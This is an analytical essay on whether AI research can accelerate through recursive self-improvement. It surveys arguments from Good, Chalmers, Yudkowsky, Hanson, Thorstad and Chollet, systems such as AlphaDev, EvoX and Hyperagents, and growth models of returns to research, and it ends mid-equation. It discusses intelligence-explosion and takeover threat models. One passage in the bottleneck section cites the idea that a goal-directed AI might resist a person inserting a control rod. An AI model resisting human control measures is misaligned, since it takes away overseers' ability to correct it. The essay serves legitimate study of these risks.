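# Whether generalising the process of generalisation makes AI research accelerate

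## What it means to generalise generalisations, and why that might speed up research

Generalising means finding one rule, concept or method that covers many cases which people used to treat separately. Part of this is abstraction, which means leaving out the details that differ between cases and naming what remains, so that later work can use it as a single unit. Researchers find generalisations with methods such as controlled experiments, statistics, search algorithms and machine learning, and they can also look for general ways to improve those methods. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual research subject because its product, an AI system, can take part in the research that leads to the next one.

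Such a process is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that improvements to a system help produce further improvements to it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some definitions of the term would fit almost any technology in human history, while others require a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The broad definition is safer to start from because it leaves open whether progress gets any faster.

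There are three separate claims about the speed of AI research. The research may have become faster once, its improvements may feed back into further improvement, and this feedback may be strong enough to keep raising the pace without more human labour, computing power or other outside input. Someone can accept that AI tools have sped up research and help to build better tools, and still expect the pace to level off.

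### From sorting a list to improving a search

A program that only has to sort the list 3, 1, 2 needs one instruction, which moves the first item to the end. The same instruction turns 2, 3, 1 into 3, 1, 2, which is not sorted. A more general routine compares the items before moving them, so it can sort any three numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a fixed sort, and describes a more general "variable sort 5" that accepts one to five items. A general-purpose sorting function accepts a list of any length, typically by splitting it into short pieces and repeatedly calling a small sort on them.

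Each of these routines covers more cases than the one before, but all of them return a sorted list. They belong to the object level, which is work on a problem. AlphaDev, the DeepMind system that Mankowitz and colleagues built, returns a sorting routine, so it belongs to the meta level, which is work on the methods people or machines use to solve such problems. It plays a game in which each move adds one machine instruction to an unfinished program, and it earns reward when the program sorts test sequences correctly and quickly. It found a three-item sort of 17 instructions where the best human version had 18, and a five-item sort of 42 against 46. The LLVM project's standard C++ library now includes its routines. The easiest way to tell the levels apart is to check whether the output is a solution or a way of getting solutions. The level depends on the problem, though, so for an engineer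 whose job is writing search programs, AlphaDev is object-level work.

The search can change as well. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write many variants of a program, scores them and builds on the good ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using it in mathematics to evolve programs that search for a construction, such as a graph with some rare property, instead of programs that generate the construction directly. AlphaEvolve's designers set its own rules for choosing which earlier programs to build on, and the system does not change them.

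*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets a program rewrite those rules. An inner loop produces and tests candidate solutions, and an outer loop revises the search strategy that the inner loop follows. A strategy decides which earlier candidate to modify, whether to ask for a small refinement or a redesign, and which other candidates to show the language model as inspiration. The outer loop tracks the best score over a window of attempts. When the score rises by less than a set threshold, a language model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier strategies performed and a description of the current candidates. The system revises its strategy because no single one suits every problem. In one task, placing AI models on graphics processors, refining the rule "use the least loaded processor" soon stops helping, and further progress requires treating the problem as packing items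 into bins.

EvoX's outer loop is still a fixed piece of design. Somebody could write a third loop to improve it, then a fourth, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this only pushes the difficulty upwards, into an infinite regress. Their way out is self-reference. They put the task agent, which does the work, and the meta agent, which modifies agents, into one program that can edit all of its own code, so the procedure for making changes is itself open to change. (In their main experiments the tests and the rule for choosing which versions to breed from stayed fixed.)

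A second-order generalisation is a general method for producing generalisations, rather than a generalisation about a particular subject. AlphaDev is a modest example, since the same method also found improvements outside sorting. Hyperagents are intended to be a much wider one.

### How an abstraction can make later discoveries cheaper

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes an older system that shows the mechanism unusually clearly. The system starts with programming tasks and a small set of basic operations. It alternates between solving tasks and two "sleep" phases. In one phase, it adds fragments that recur across its solutions to a library as new operations. In the other, it trains a neural network to predict which operations a new task will need. After six rounds, it took under ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list with five library calls, in effect taking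 the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the original operations, and brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

The gap is so large because the difficulty of the search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of options at each step and depth is the number of steps in the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten options at each step. A 32-step program is then one of 10^32 candidates. If new abstractions triple the options to thirty but cut the program to five steps, the number of candidates falls to about 24 million. New abstractions also build on old ones. For example, the nth-largest function calls a maximum function that DreamCoder had learned earlier.

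So abstraction can speed up the search for further abstractions by a huge factor. But the famous figure compares the sixth round with the starting point, and the quick search had a trained network to guide it, while the brute-force search did not. To test for acceleration, we need to compare each round with the one just before it, because the total saving could be huge even if each round helped less than the last.

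### The argument in four premises

The argument for acceleration has a long history, and its best-known version is the statistician I. J. Good's from 1965. In terms of generalisation it goes like this:

1. People or AI systems can generalise the methods by which they find generalisations.
2. The result improves the improver, meaning whatever produces the improvements: a person, a research group, a program or an AI system.
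3. The improved improver can do the same again.
4. Each round yields at least as much as the last, in proportion to what is already there and per unit of time.

If all four hold, progress never drops below a constant percentage rate, and it accelerates whenever rounds yield more than the ones before.

EvoX and Hyperagents are decent evidence that methods of search and improvement can themselves be searched over. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They stress that a system can get better at its tasks without its improver getting better. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that gets better at writing poetry need not get better at modifying its own code. A link between task skill and self-improvement is much more plausible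 for a coding agent, because modifying itself is also coding.

The quantity to look for is recursive gain, which is an improved system's greater ability to produce the next improvement with the same resources. Sunehag (2026) defines it formally in *From Grind to Grasp*. He measures each step against the system that produced it, because a fixed level of performance can become easier to reach from one generation to the next without a comparable further improvement becoming easier.

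Premises 1 to 3 describe a loop that runs and can keep running, but only the premise about returns concerns its speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, finds that Good's argument depends on a similar premise, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" and thinks denying it is the most promising way to resist the argument. Some definitions of an intelligence explosion build this assumption in. The wiki of the web forum LessWrong says that an explosion happens when a machine gets "fast, consistent returns" on work put into improving its own cognitive powers. Under that definition, finding a machine that improves itself does not show that an explosion has begun, because the returns must still be established. Zhang and colleagues write only that progress can "in principle"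 become self-accelerating once the improver can itself be improved, and their own results do not establish that it does.

The phrase "at least as much, in proportion" also needs a scale. Chalmers observes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. A common choice in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so A doubles when the computing power needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The scale is convenient because it has natural units, but A can accelerate while capability does not, for example if capability reaches an upper limit.

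### The same loop with different returns

The table shows five versions of a hypothetical improver that starts at level 1 and improves itself in rounds. Each version gains 50 per cent in the first round.

| Gain in successive rounds | Length of rounds | Level after ten rounds | Long-run course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, … | one year each | 2.38 | stays below about 2.4 |
| 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%, … | one year each | 6 | linear, no ceiling |
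| 50% every time | one year each | 58 | exponential |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, … | one year each | 712 | faster than exponential |
| 50% every time | one year, six months, three months, … | 58, in just under two years | passes every finite level within two years |

In every row the improver gets better in every round, for ever, but endless improvement can still add up to very little. In the top row the improver never reaches two and a half times its starting level, because 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … converges. Chalmers describes a similar case, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence in that case never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

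The bottom row has the same gains as the exponential one but a different generation time, which is the time one turn of the loop takes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of the designers' work. Once AI systems are the designers, the next doubling takes two calendar years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which is the premise about returns again. Shrinking rounds also don't always add up to a finite time. If they last a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, a thousand of them take about seven and a half years and the total keeps growing without limit, so growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

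Models of research usually replace rounds with continuous time and ask about an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, other inputs held fixed. Here the input is the present level of efficiency, A, and the output is the amount of new efficiency that research adds per year. If that elasticity has a constant value ε, then

dA/dt = c × A^ε

where c is a constant that stands for everything outside the loop. With ε = 0, research adds the same amount every year and growth is linear. With ε between 0 and 1, the yearly additions grow but the percentage growth rate falls. With ε = 1 the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth, and above 1 it rises as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues use this threshold of one as their test for self-sustaining acceleration, after adding up all the routes by which A affects its own growth. (Growth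 models often express the same condition through two parameters, lambda and beta, and their ratio r, the returns to research effort.) Falling short of one is not the same as hitting a ceiling. In this equation A grows without limit even at ε = 0, so the top row of the table, where progress all but stops, is a harsher case than ordinary diminishing returns.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a worked example of the threshold. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent per period. When inputs reach 400, they must grow by twice as many units to keep the same percentage. If output has also doubled, to 40, growth stays at 1 per cent, with positive feedback but no acceleration. If output has quadrupled, to 80, growth is 2 per cent, and at 800 units of input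 and 320 of output it is 4 per cent.

That quadrupling corresponds to ε = 2, and any constant elasticity above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, meaning that A grows without limit within a finite time. If A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the solution for ε = 2 is A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. Efficiency doubles after six months, reaches ten times its starting value after about eleven, and has no finite value at the end of the year. Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity, if the elasticity stays above 1 but falls towards 1 quickly enough as A rises.

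The four shapes can be told apart by their doubling times. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under faster-than-exponential growth, doubling times shrink, and in singular growth they shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date. Forethought's historical example is the human population, whose successive doublings from about 200 million in the year 0 took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

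In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that physics rules out Type II, as well as eternal exponential growth. Such curves can therefore only describe a limited period, before something such as land or energy constrains growth. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the finite-time case, whereas Chalmers uses it for any rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines building their successors, with or without a mathematical singularity.

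### One-off speed-ups

Suppose efficiency has been growing by 30 per cent a year, new AI tools arrive, and it then grows by 60 per cent a year indefinitely. This is a one-off speed-up, because the growth rate rises once and then stays constant, even though the gap between the new path and the old one widens every year. Trammell and Korinek's example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's growth rate from near zero to a little over two per cent a year. In self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate would keep rising, from 60 per cent to 70 and then 90, even with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed.

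The condition about outside inputs matters because growth in those inputs can also speed up research. Sunehag describes how progress can accelerate in calendar time even while comparable advances require more and more total work, because more people and machines join in and share what they find. An upward-bending chart of AI progress could reflect that process, a one-off speed-up still working its way through research, or a loop whose elasticity is above one. Telling them apart requires data on the inputs as well as the results. Even then the answer may hold only for a while, since elasticities can change as efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts in which their total passes one and later falls back.

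## Arguments from how ideas and intelligence work

People were debating whether AI research would accelerate long before any AI system could do research. With no data, they reasoned from general facts about minds, evolution, tools and ideas. Most of their arguments give decent support to the claim that improvements can feed back into further improvements. Acceleration also requires the fourth premise above, that each round of improvement yields at least as large a proportional gain per unit of time as the last. Few of the arguments offer much support for that premise, and some don't address it.

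### Better designers of better designers

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. If people build the first one, M1, it can design a machine, M2, that is better than anything they could have designed, including M1. If M2 is a better designer than M1, it can design a better machine still, M3, and so on. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

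This reasoning implies that each machine in the sequence is better than the one before, but doesn't show by how much. M1 is by definition much better than people, yet M2 could be only slightly better than M1, and M3 better than M2 by even less. Good's argument therefore supports only the first three premises.

Chalmers calls the missing premise, that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence, the proportionality thesis. He also shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence", which some researchers doubt names any single thing. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity, one where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming ability. The capacity doesn't have to amplify itself forever, since 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase if each system is 1.1 times as capable as its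 maker. But people mostly care about other capacities, such as doing science, and these explode only if they rise along with the self-amplifying one. The thesis also doesn't cover how fast this happens. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption, that later designers will run on hardware much faster than brains.

He gives little evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10 per cent gain in the relevant capacities to lead to breakthroughs that give the next generation a gain of more than 10 per cent. He also compares Alan Turing with an average person, whose design abilities seem to differ fairly little even though Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

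Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. The most damaging point is that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so the example contains no second round of design and gives no evidence about whether one would have yielded as much as the first.

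In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to have at least a fixed minimum size. That is logically correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on whether such steps exist. Chalmers seems to agree, since he wrote that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

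He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teachers do teach teachers, so the loop exists, yet nobody expects the explosion. One likely reason is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Another is that teachers can't change the limits of their pupils' human brains, whereas a designer of AI systems has more freedom to change the system.

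### When the optimiser can change itself

Yudkowsky built his own case on that freedom in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, republished as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He calls any process that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities an optimisation process, including natural selection and human thought. In biology, cats and butterflies are at the object level and natural selection is at the meta level. Genes hardly ever change how natural selection works, though he names cells, DNA and sexual reproduction as exceptions. Similarly, people's discoveries lead to more discoveries, but the brain that makes them has had much the same structure since agriculture began.

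Yudkowsky uses the term "protected" meta level for a process that does the optimising but is not itself changed by it. In his view, history has mostly consisted of optimisers working at a steady rate, with an occasional jump when something such as writing or science reached the meta level. An AI system that could understand and rewrite its own source code would have no protected level. He describes the effect as folding a graph in on itself. For example, a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed covers distance linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, that distance grows exponentially.

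The wheelbarrow is only one case, and other cases give different results. Let W be the total research work done so far and A the resulting capability. At first, people do the work at a steady rate. Later, an AI system does it at a rate proportional to A.

| How capability depends on total work | Growth of A with steady human work | Growth of A when the AI system does the work |
|---|---|---|
| A = √W | slower and slower | linear |
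| A = W | linear | exponential |
| A = W² | quadratic | infinite in finite time |

Closing the loop speeds up growth in every row, but the percentage growth rate keeps rising only in the bottom row, where capability grows more than proportionally with total work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a faster kind of growth, but whether that growth is explosive still depends on how capability scales with total work.

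Yudkowsky himself asks why nobody can keep running an optimising compiler on its own source code to get something faster and faster. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler looks for instructions that run quickly. When it translates its own source code, the result can be a faster compiler. But this faster compiler knows the same tricks as the old one, so when it translates the source code again it produces the same instructions and the gains stop. The compiler has improved itself, and all that comes of it is a one-off speed-up. (Yudkowsky raises the same question about Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb and ran out of steam.)

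### Testing the idea against history

Hanson calls Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" and tries to derive predictions from it. If meta-level changes matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson checks this against five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and perhaps two of them fit. In the human record, the arrival of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by roughly similar amounts, though Yudkowsky's ranking seems to imply that the arrival of humans should have changed them much more than the other two.

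The causes don't fit well either. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming, so Hanson thinks it more likely that farming led to writing than the reverse. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry, and he guesses that the new ingredient was networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support. He accepts that meta-level innovations are probably stronger, other things being equal, but he thinks the correlation is weak. He also thinks that a system that can change its own meta level won't necessarily have the wisdom to make useful changes.

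Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict population or output. He would measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which need not match growth. A new kind of wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better may take over while the total number of wolves falls, because prey is limited. He does think farming mattered, because it meant many more brains and enough surplus food to support specialists. A commenter in LessWrong's rerun of the exchange adds that a change at a deeper level takes longer to show up in results.

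Hanson replied by asking why, if past speed-ups have no connection with meta-level changes, we should worry that a future meta-level change will cause one. The challenge is fair, because each of Yudkowsky's qualifications makes his view harder to refute but also takes away some of the historical support it seemed to have. Still, Hanson's data can't rule out the scenario Yudkowsky cares about most, because no past optimiser could rewrite itself completely.

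Hanson's second historical case, on a smaller scale, is about tools that help to improve other tools. A group of such tools can improve together very quickly for a while, but he counts only three of these "storms" in human history that substantially changed the world's growth rate. He imagines UberTool, a company that keeps its tools to itself and uses them only to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came closest to trying something like it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

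Hanson explains the failure of Engelbart's team by arguing that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributes the failure partly to weak recursion, since the team's output was slow to feed back into its own work. Both could be right. Better software did not improve the engineers' brains, which still had to do most of the thinking.

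A research field can be recursive without any single system that rewrites itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI progress as a loop that runs through many specialised tools and the people who use them. For example, researchers once worked out gradients (the directions in which to adjust a neural network) by hand for every new type of model. Software automated this, which allowed many more people to experiment with neural networks. On this account, removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution. This makes the loop more plausible, but it also means that its speed depends heavily on the slowest remaining step.

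### Self-reference in place of an endless ladder

Hyperagents can edit all of their own code, so they don't need an endless series of improvers, each improving the one before. In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter version, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with a program that works on some task and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its information about the environment, its goal, and its own code. The searcher tries to prove that switching to a proposed rewrite of this code now has a higher expected payoff than carrying on. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to take those alternatives into account. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the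 rewrite.

The rewrite can change the proof searcher too. Its expected payoff therefore includes the effects of any later rewrites it makes easier or harder, so the machine needs no separate theorem about improving how it improves itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe this as a collapse of all the meta-levels into one. Such a program can refer to itself without paradox, because Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain their own description and calculate with it. The simplest examples are programs that print their own source code.

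The machine must prove that a rewrite is beneficial, but the benefit can be arbitrarily small. If each rewrite gained half as much as the one before, the machine could prove every one worthwhile and still level off. It also has to find each proof, and later ones may take longer. A proof may not exist, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove. Without a proof, the machine keeps running its original program, even if the change would help enormously.

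Schmidhuber argued in the 2012 symposium that self-referential machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was more cautious because working implementations lagged far behind the theory. Later self-improving programs mostly tested their changes instead of proving that they were improvements. Testing lets them accept many more changes, including some that only look like improvements. With either method, a program that can improve itself doesn't need an endless series of higher-level programs to improve it, but how much each round of improvement will yield remains an open question.

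### What reinvestment has to return

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the main open question (*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013). These returns are what a system gains by using its intelligence to get itself faster computers, more computing power or better algorithms. He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942.

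A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, as the products of the split atoms break down further. Without those late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

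Both piles multiply their neutrons by the same factor, k, each generation, yet one doubles about 1,200 times as fast. In AI research, a gain that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while a gain from rewriting software or renting more servers is like a prompt one. Even the faster pile grows only exponentially. Faster-than-exponential growth would require k to rise or the generations to get shorter.

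Yudkowsky sketches three possible futures:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step. An AI system that puts work w into improving itself gets log(w) back, and reinvesting this adds next to nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the returns run 6.908, 6.915, 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems behave much like human researchers in a growing economy, and k stays slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.
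- In an "intelligence explosion", prompt k is well above 1, and the first system to reach this point improves very quickly, without waiting for new factories.

Yudkowsky favours an explosion, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He admits that this is a drastic simplification, and it is also weaker support for an explosion than it may seem. Natural selection was a roughly steady outside optimiser, so equal steps in equal times correspond to the middle row of the table above. Under the same conditions, a system that took over the work of improving itself would grow exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Treating the steps as equal also requires a scale for comparing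 brains, and a different scale would give a different row.

His other reason is that human discoveries never made human brains larger or faster, while an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to gain more than people have from the same discoveries, but it doesn't establish that the gains would stay large after the first few rounds of improvement.

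### Building on one's own abstractions

Another argument for a sudden change concerns abstraction. A simple learning system improves its rules by trial and error, so it needs constant feedback from outside. A system that can form new concepts, reason with them and use them to form further concepts could improve a great deal on its own, even in unfamiliar fields. On this view, there is a threshold beyond which a system no longer depends on others for its progress.

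The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar idea about machines that build machines. In the passages that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang quote, he says that a machine below some critical size can only make machines simpler than itself. Above that size, a properly arranged process can produce ever more complex machines and "become explosive". He did not define complexity precisely, and he described what such a process could do without estimating how fast it would happen.

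Sceptics of the threshold accept that a system either can or cannot build such chains of concepts. But they expect the underlying skills to improve gradually, and they expect other feedback loops, in which AI tools help people build better AI tools, to be running already by the time a system crosses the threshold. They see no particular reason for the new loop to be much stronger than those. If it is stronger, they would expect the rate of progress to change, without a jump in capability when the system crosses the threshold.

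Defenders answer that existing data may already contain answers that nobody has worked out. AI systems learned to predict the shapes of proteins better than any method people had designed by hand, so the data already contained what was needed for a better method. If other sciences are like this, a system could make many discoveries as fast as it could compute, without waiting for experiments. The protein result is a good example of a single large gain. But it depended on decades of laboratory work to determine the shapes of known proteins, and once a system has drawn the conclusions that a body of data supports, it needs new data.

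The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) gives a more exact model of how ideas accumulate, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs gave a useful idea and people could try every pair immediately, the number of new ideas each year would grow roughly as the square of the stock. That means ε = 2 in the equation from the previous section, and growth would become infinite in finite time.

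However, it takes time and money to test combinations of ideas and turn the promising ones into something that works. Researchers who can examine 1,000 pairs a year will examine 1,000 whether there are 5,000 to choose from or 5 billion. In Weitzman's model, the number of possible combinations eventually exceeds the economy's capacity to develop them, and growth approaches a constant rate that depends on how much the economy saves and invests in new ideas.

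AI could matter a great deal here because it adds to the capacity to examine combinations of ideas, which is what runs short. If the number of combinations that AI systems can examine grows in proportion to A, a constant share of them are useful, and each useful one raises A by a constant percentage, progress is faster than exponential. Returns fall if useful combinations become rarer or each one adds less. Weitzman's argument therefore makes a shortage of possible ideas look unlikely, but good ideas and ways to recognise them may still be scarce.

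### Minds that depend on their surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues against the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. He says intelligence always depends on its situation. A brain works together with a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. A person who grew up without any of these would achieve very little, however good their brain was. In his view, improving the brain alone would soon run into limits set by everything else.

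In his 2012 reply to critics who had stressed embodiment and culture, Chalmers argues that if these are essential to intelligence, designers can supply them, for example by giving an AI system a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 posts that the rule "test ideas by experiment" contributes less to science than the brain does, although people talk as if the two contributed equally, because telling chimpanzees to follow the rule would get nowhere. Surroundings may limit what a mind can do, but a better mind also gets more out of the same surroundings.

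Chollet's stronger argument is about science, which is already recursive. Scientists invent mathematics, instruments and computers that make later science easier, and society has put exponentially more people and money into the work. Progress still looks roughly linear to him. Discoveries get harder, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and researchers need longer training to cover a narrower area. Unlike most of these arguments, this one offers evidence about the fourth premise, although "linear" is a loose judgement because scientific progress has no natural unit.

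It is unclear which of these constraints would still slow AI research. Copies of a trained AI system need no further years of education, and they could share results more easily than people do. Yudkowsky would add that science has always relied on human brains whose basic design it has not changed. But neither difference makes the remaining discoveries easier.

### Why returns might fall

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He gives the example of American regulators, who approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in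 computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that this kind of depletion comes from the problem being studied, so it would slow any researcher, including AI systems that might be better than people at holding a large body of knowledge.

He is probably right that discoveries get harder, but that alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because the amount of research work grows too. In the bottom row of the table, A = W². If the system does one unit of work a year when A is 1, A grows at a rate of 200 per cent a year at that point. When W has doubled to 2, A is 4, so the system does four units a year and A grows at a rate of 400 per cent. Each unit of work now produces half as much percentage growth, but the growth rate has still doubled. Growth keeps accelerating as long as the loop adds research work faster than productivity falls.

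Bottlenecks are harder to get around. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only a one-off, tenfold speed-up. Thorstad sees many possible bottlenecks, such as mining, building chip plants and generating electricity, as well as algorithms that may already be close to the best possible. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system would look for ways round an obstacle. In his reactor example, the uranium bricks don't resist when someone inserts a neutron-absorbing rod, but an AI system with goals might. This reply works only if a way round exists, and some physical steps may have none.

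Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Algorithmic efficiency also grows exponentially, although Thorstad could reply that it measures savings in computing power rather than intelligence.

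Thorstad's strongest point is how much the singularity hypothesis claims. As he defines it, accelerating growth must continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so a few rounds of high returns would be no evidence for it. Two replies therefore defend weaker claims. *Rebooting the Singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety quickly. Thorstad leaves some room for this, since he allows that falling productivity may not threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

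### Which disagreements are about facts

Yudkowsky proposed that everyone in the debate write down how they expect improvement to vary with reinvested effort, as a curve, and say which historical observations would rule that curve out. Much of the argument between him and Thorstad would then be about the exponent that links total research work to capability. Researchers can estimate that exponent from records of past work and progress, provided they agree on a scale and separate the effect of better algorithms from that of the extra computing power laboratories bought over the same years.

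Researchers could test the feedback directly by giving an older and a newer AI system the same computing power and time to build a successor. If the newer system produces the larger improvement, there is a recursive gain. Repeating the test over several generations would show whether that gain grows or shrinks, which neither Good's argument nor the Turing example can do. Researchers could use a similar comparison to examine Hanson's doubt about meta-level innovations. They would put equal effort into improving solutions and into improving the methods that find them, then check which had led to more progress several rounds later.

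The threshold argument would gain support if a system kept making useful discoveries long after researchers cut off its access to new experimental results. Researchers could estimate the effect of Chollet's and Thorstad's bottlenecks by recording how long AI projects spend on thinking, writing code, waiting for computing power and running experiments. They could then work out how much faster the whole process would become if AI did some of these steps almost instantly.

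Other disagreements are partly about what words mean, such as whether intelligence is a single thing or how small the difference between Turing and an average person was. Algorithmic efficiency avoids these disagreements, though it is a narrower measure. How long high returns would last is a factual question, but measurements can only cover rounds that have already happened.

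## Economic models of research that improves its own tools

Economists had an equation for research that builds on its own results long before anyone applied it to AI. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow about twice as fast. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that this did not fit industralised countries, where the number of researchers had risen for decades without a matching rise in growth. Jones revised the equation, and most models of accelerating AI research start from his version.

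Applied to AI, the equation is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

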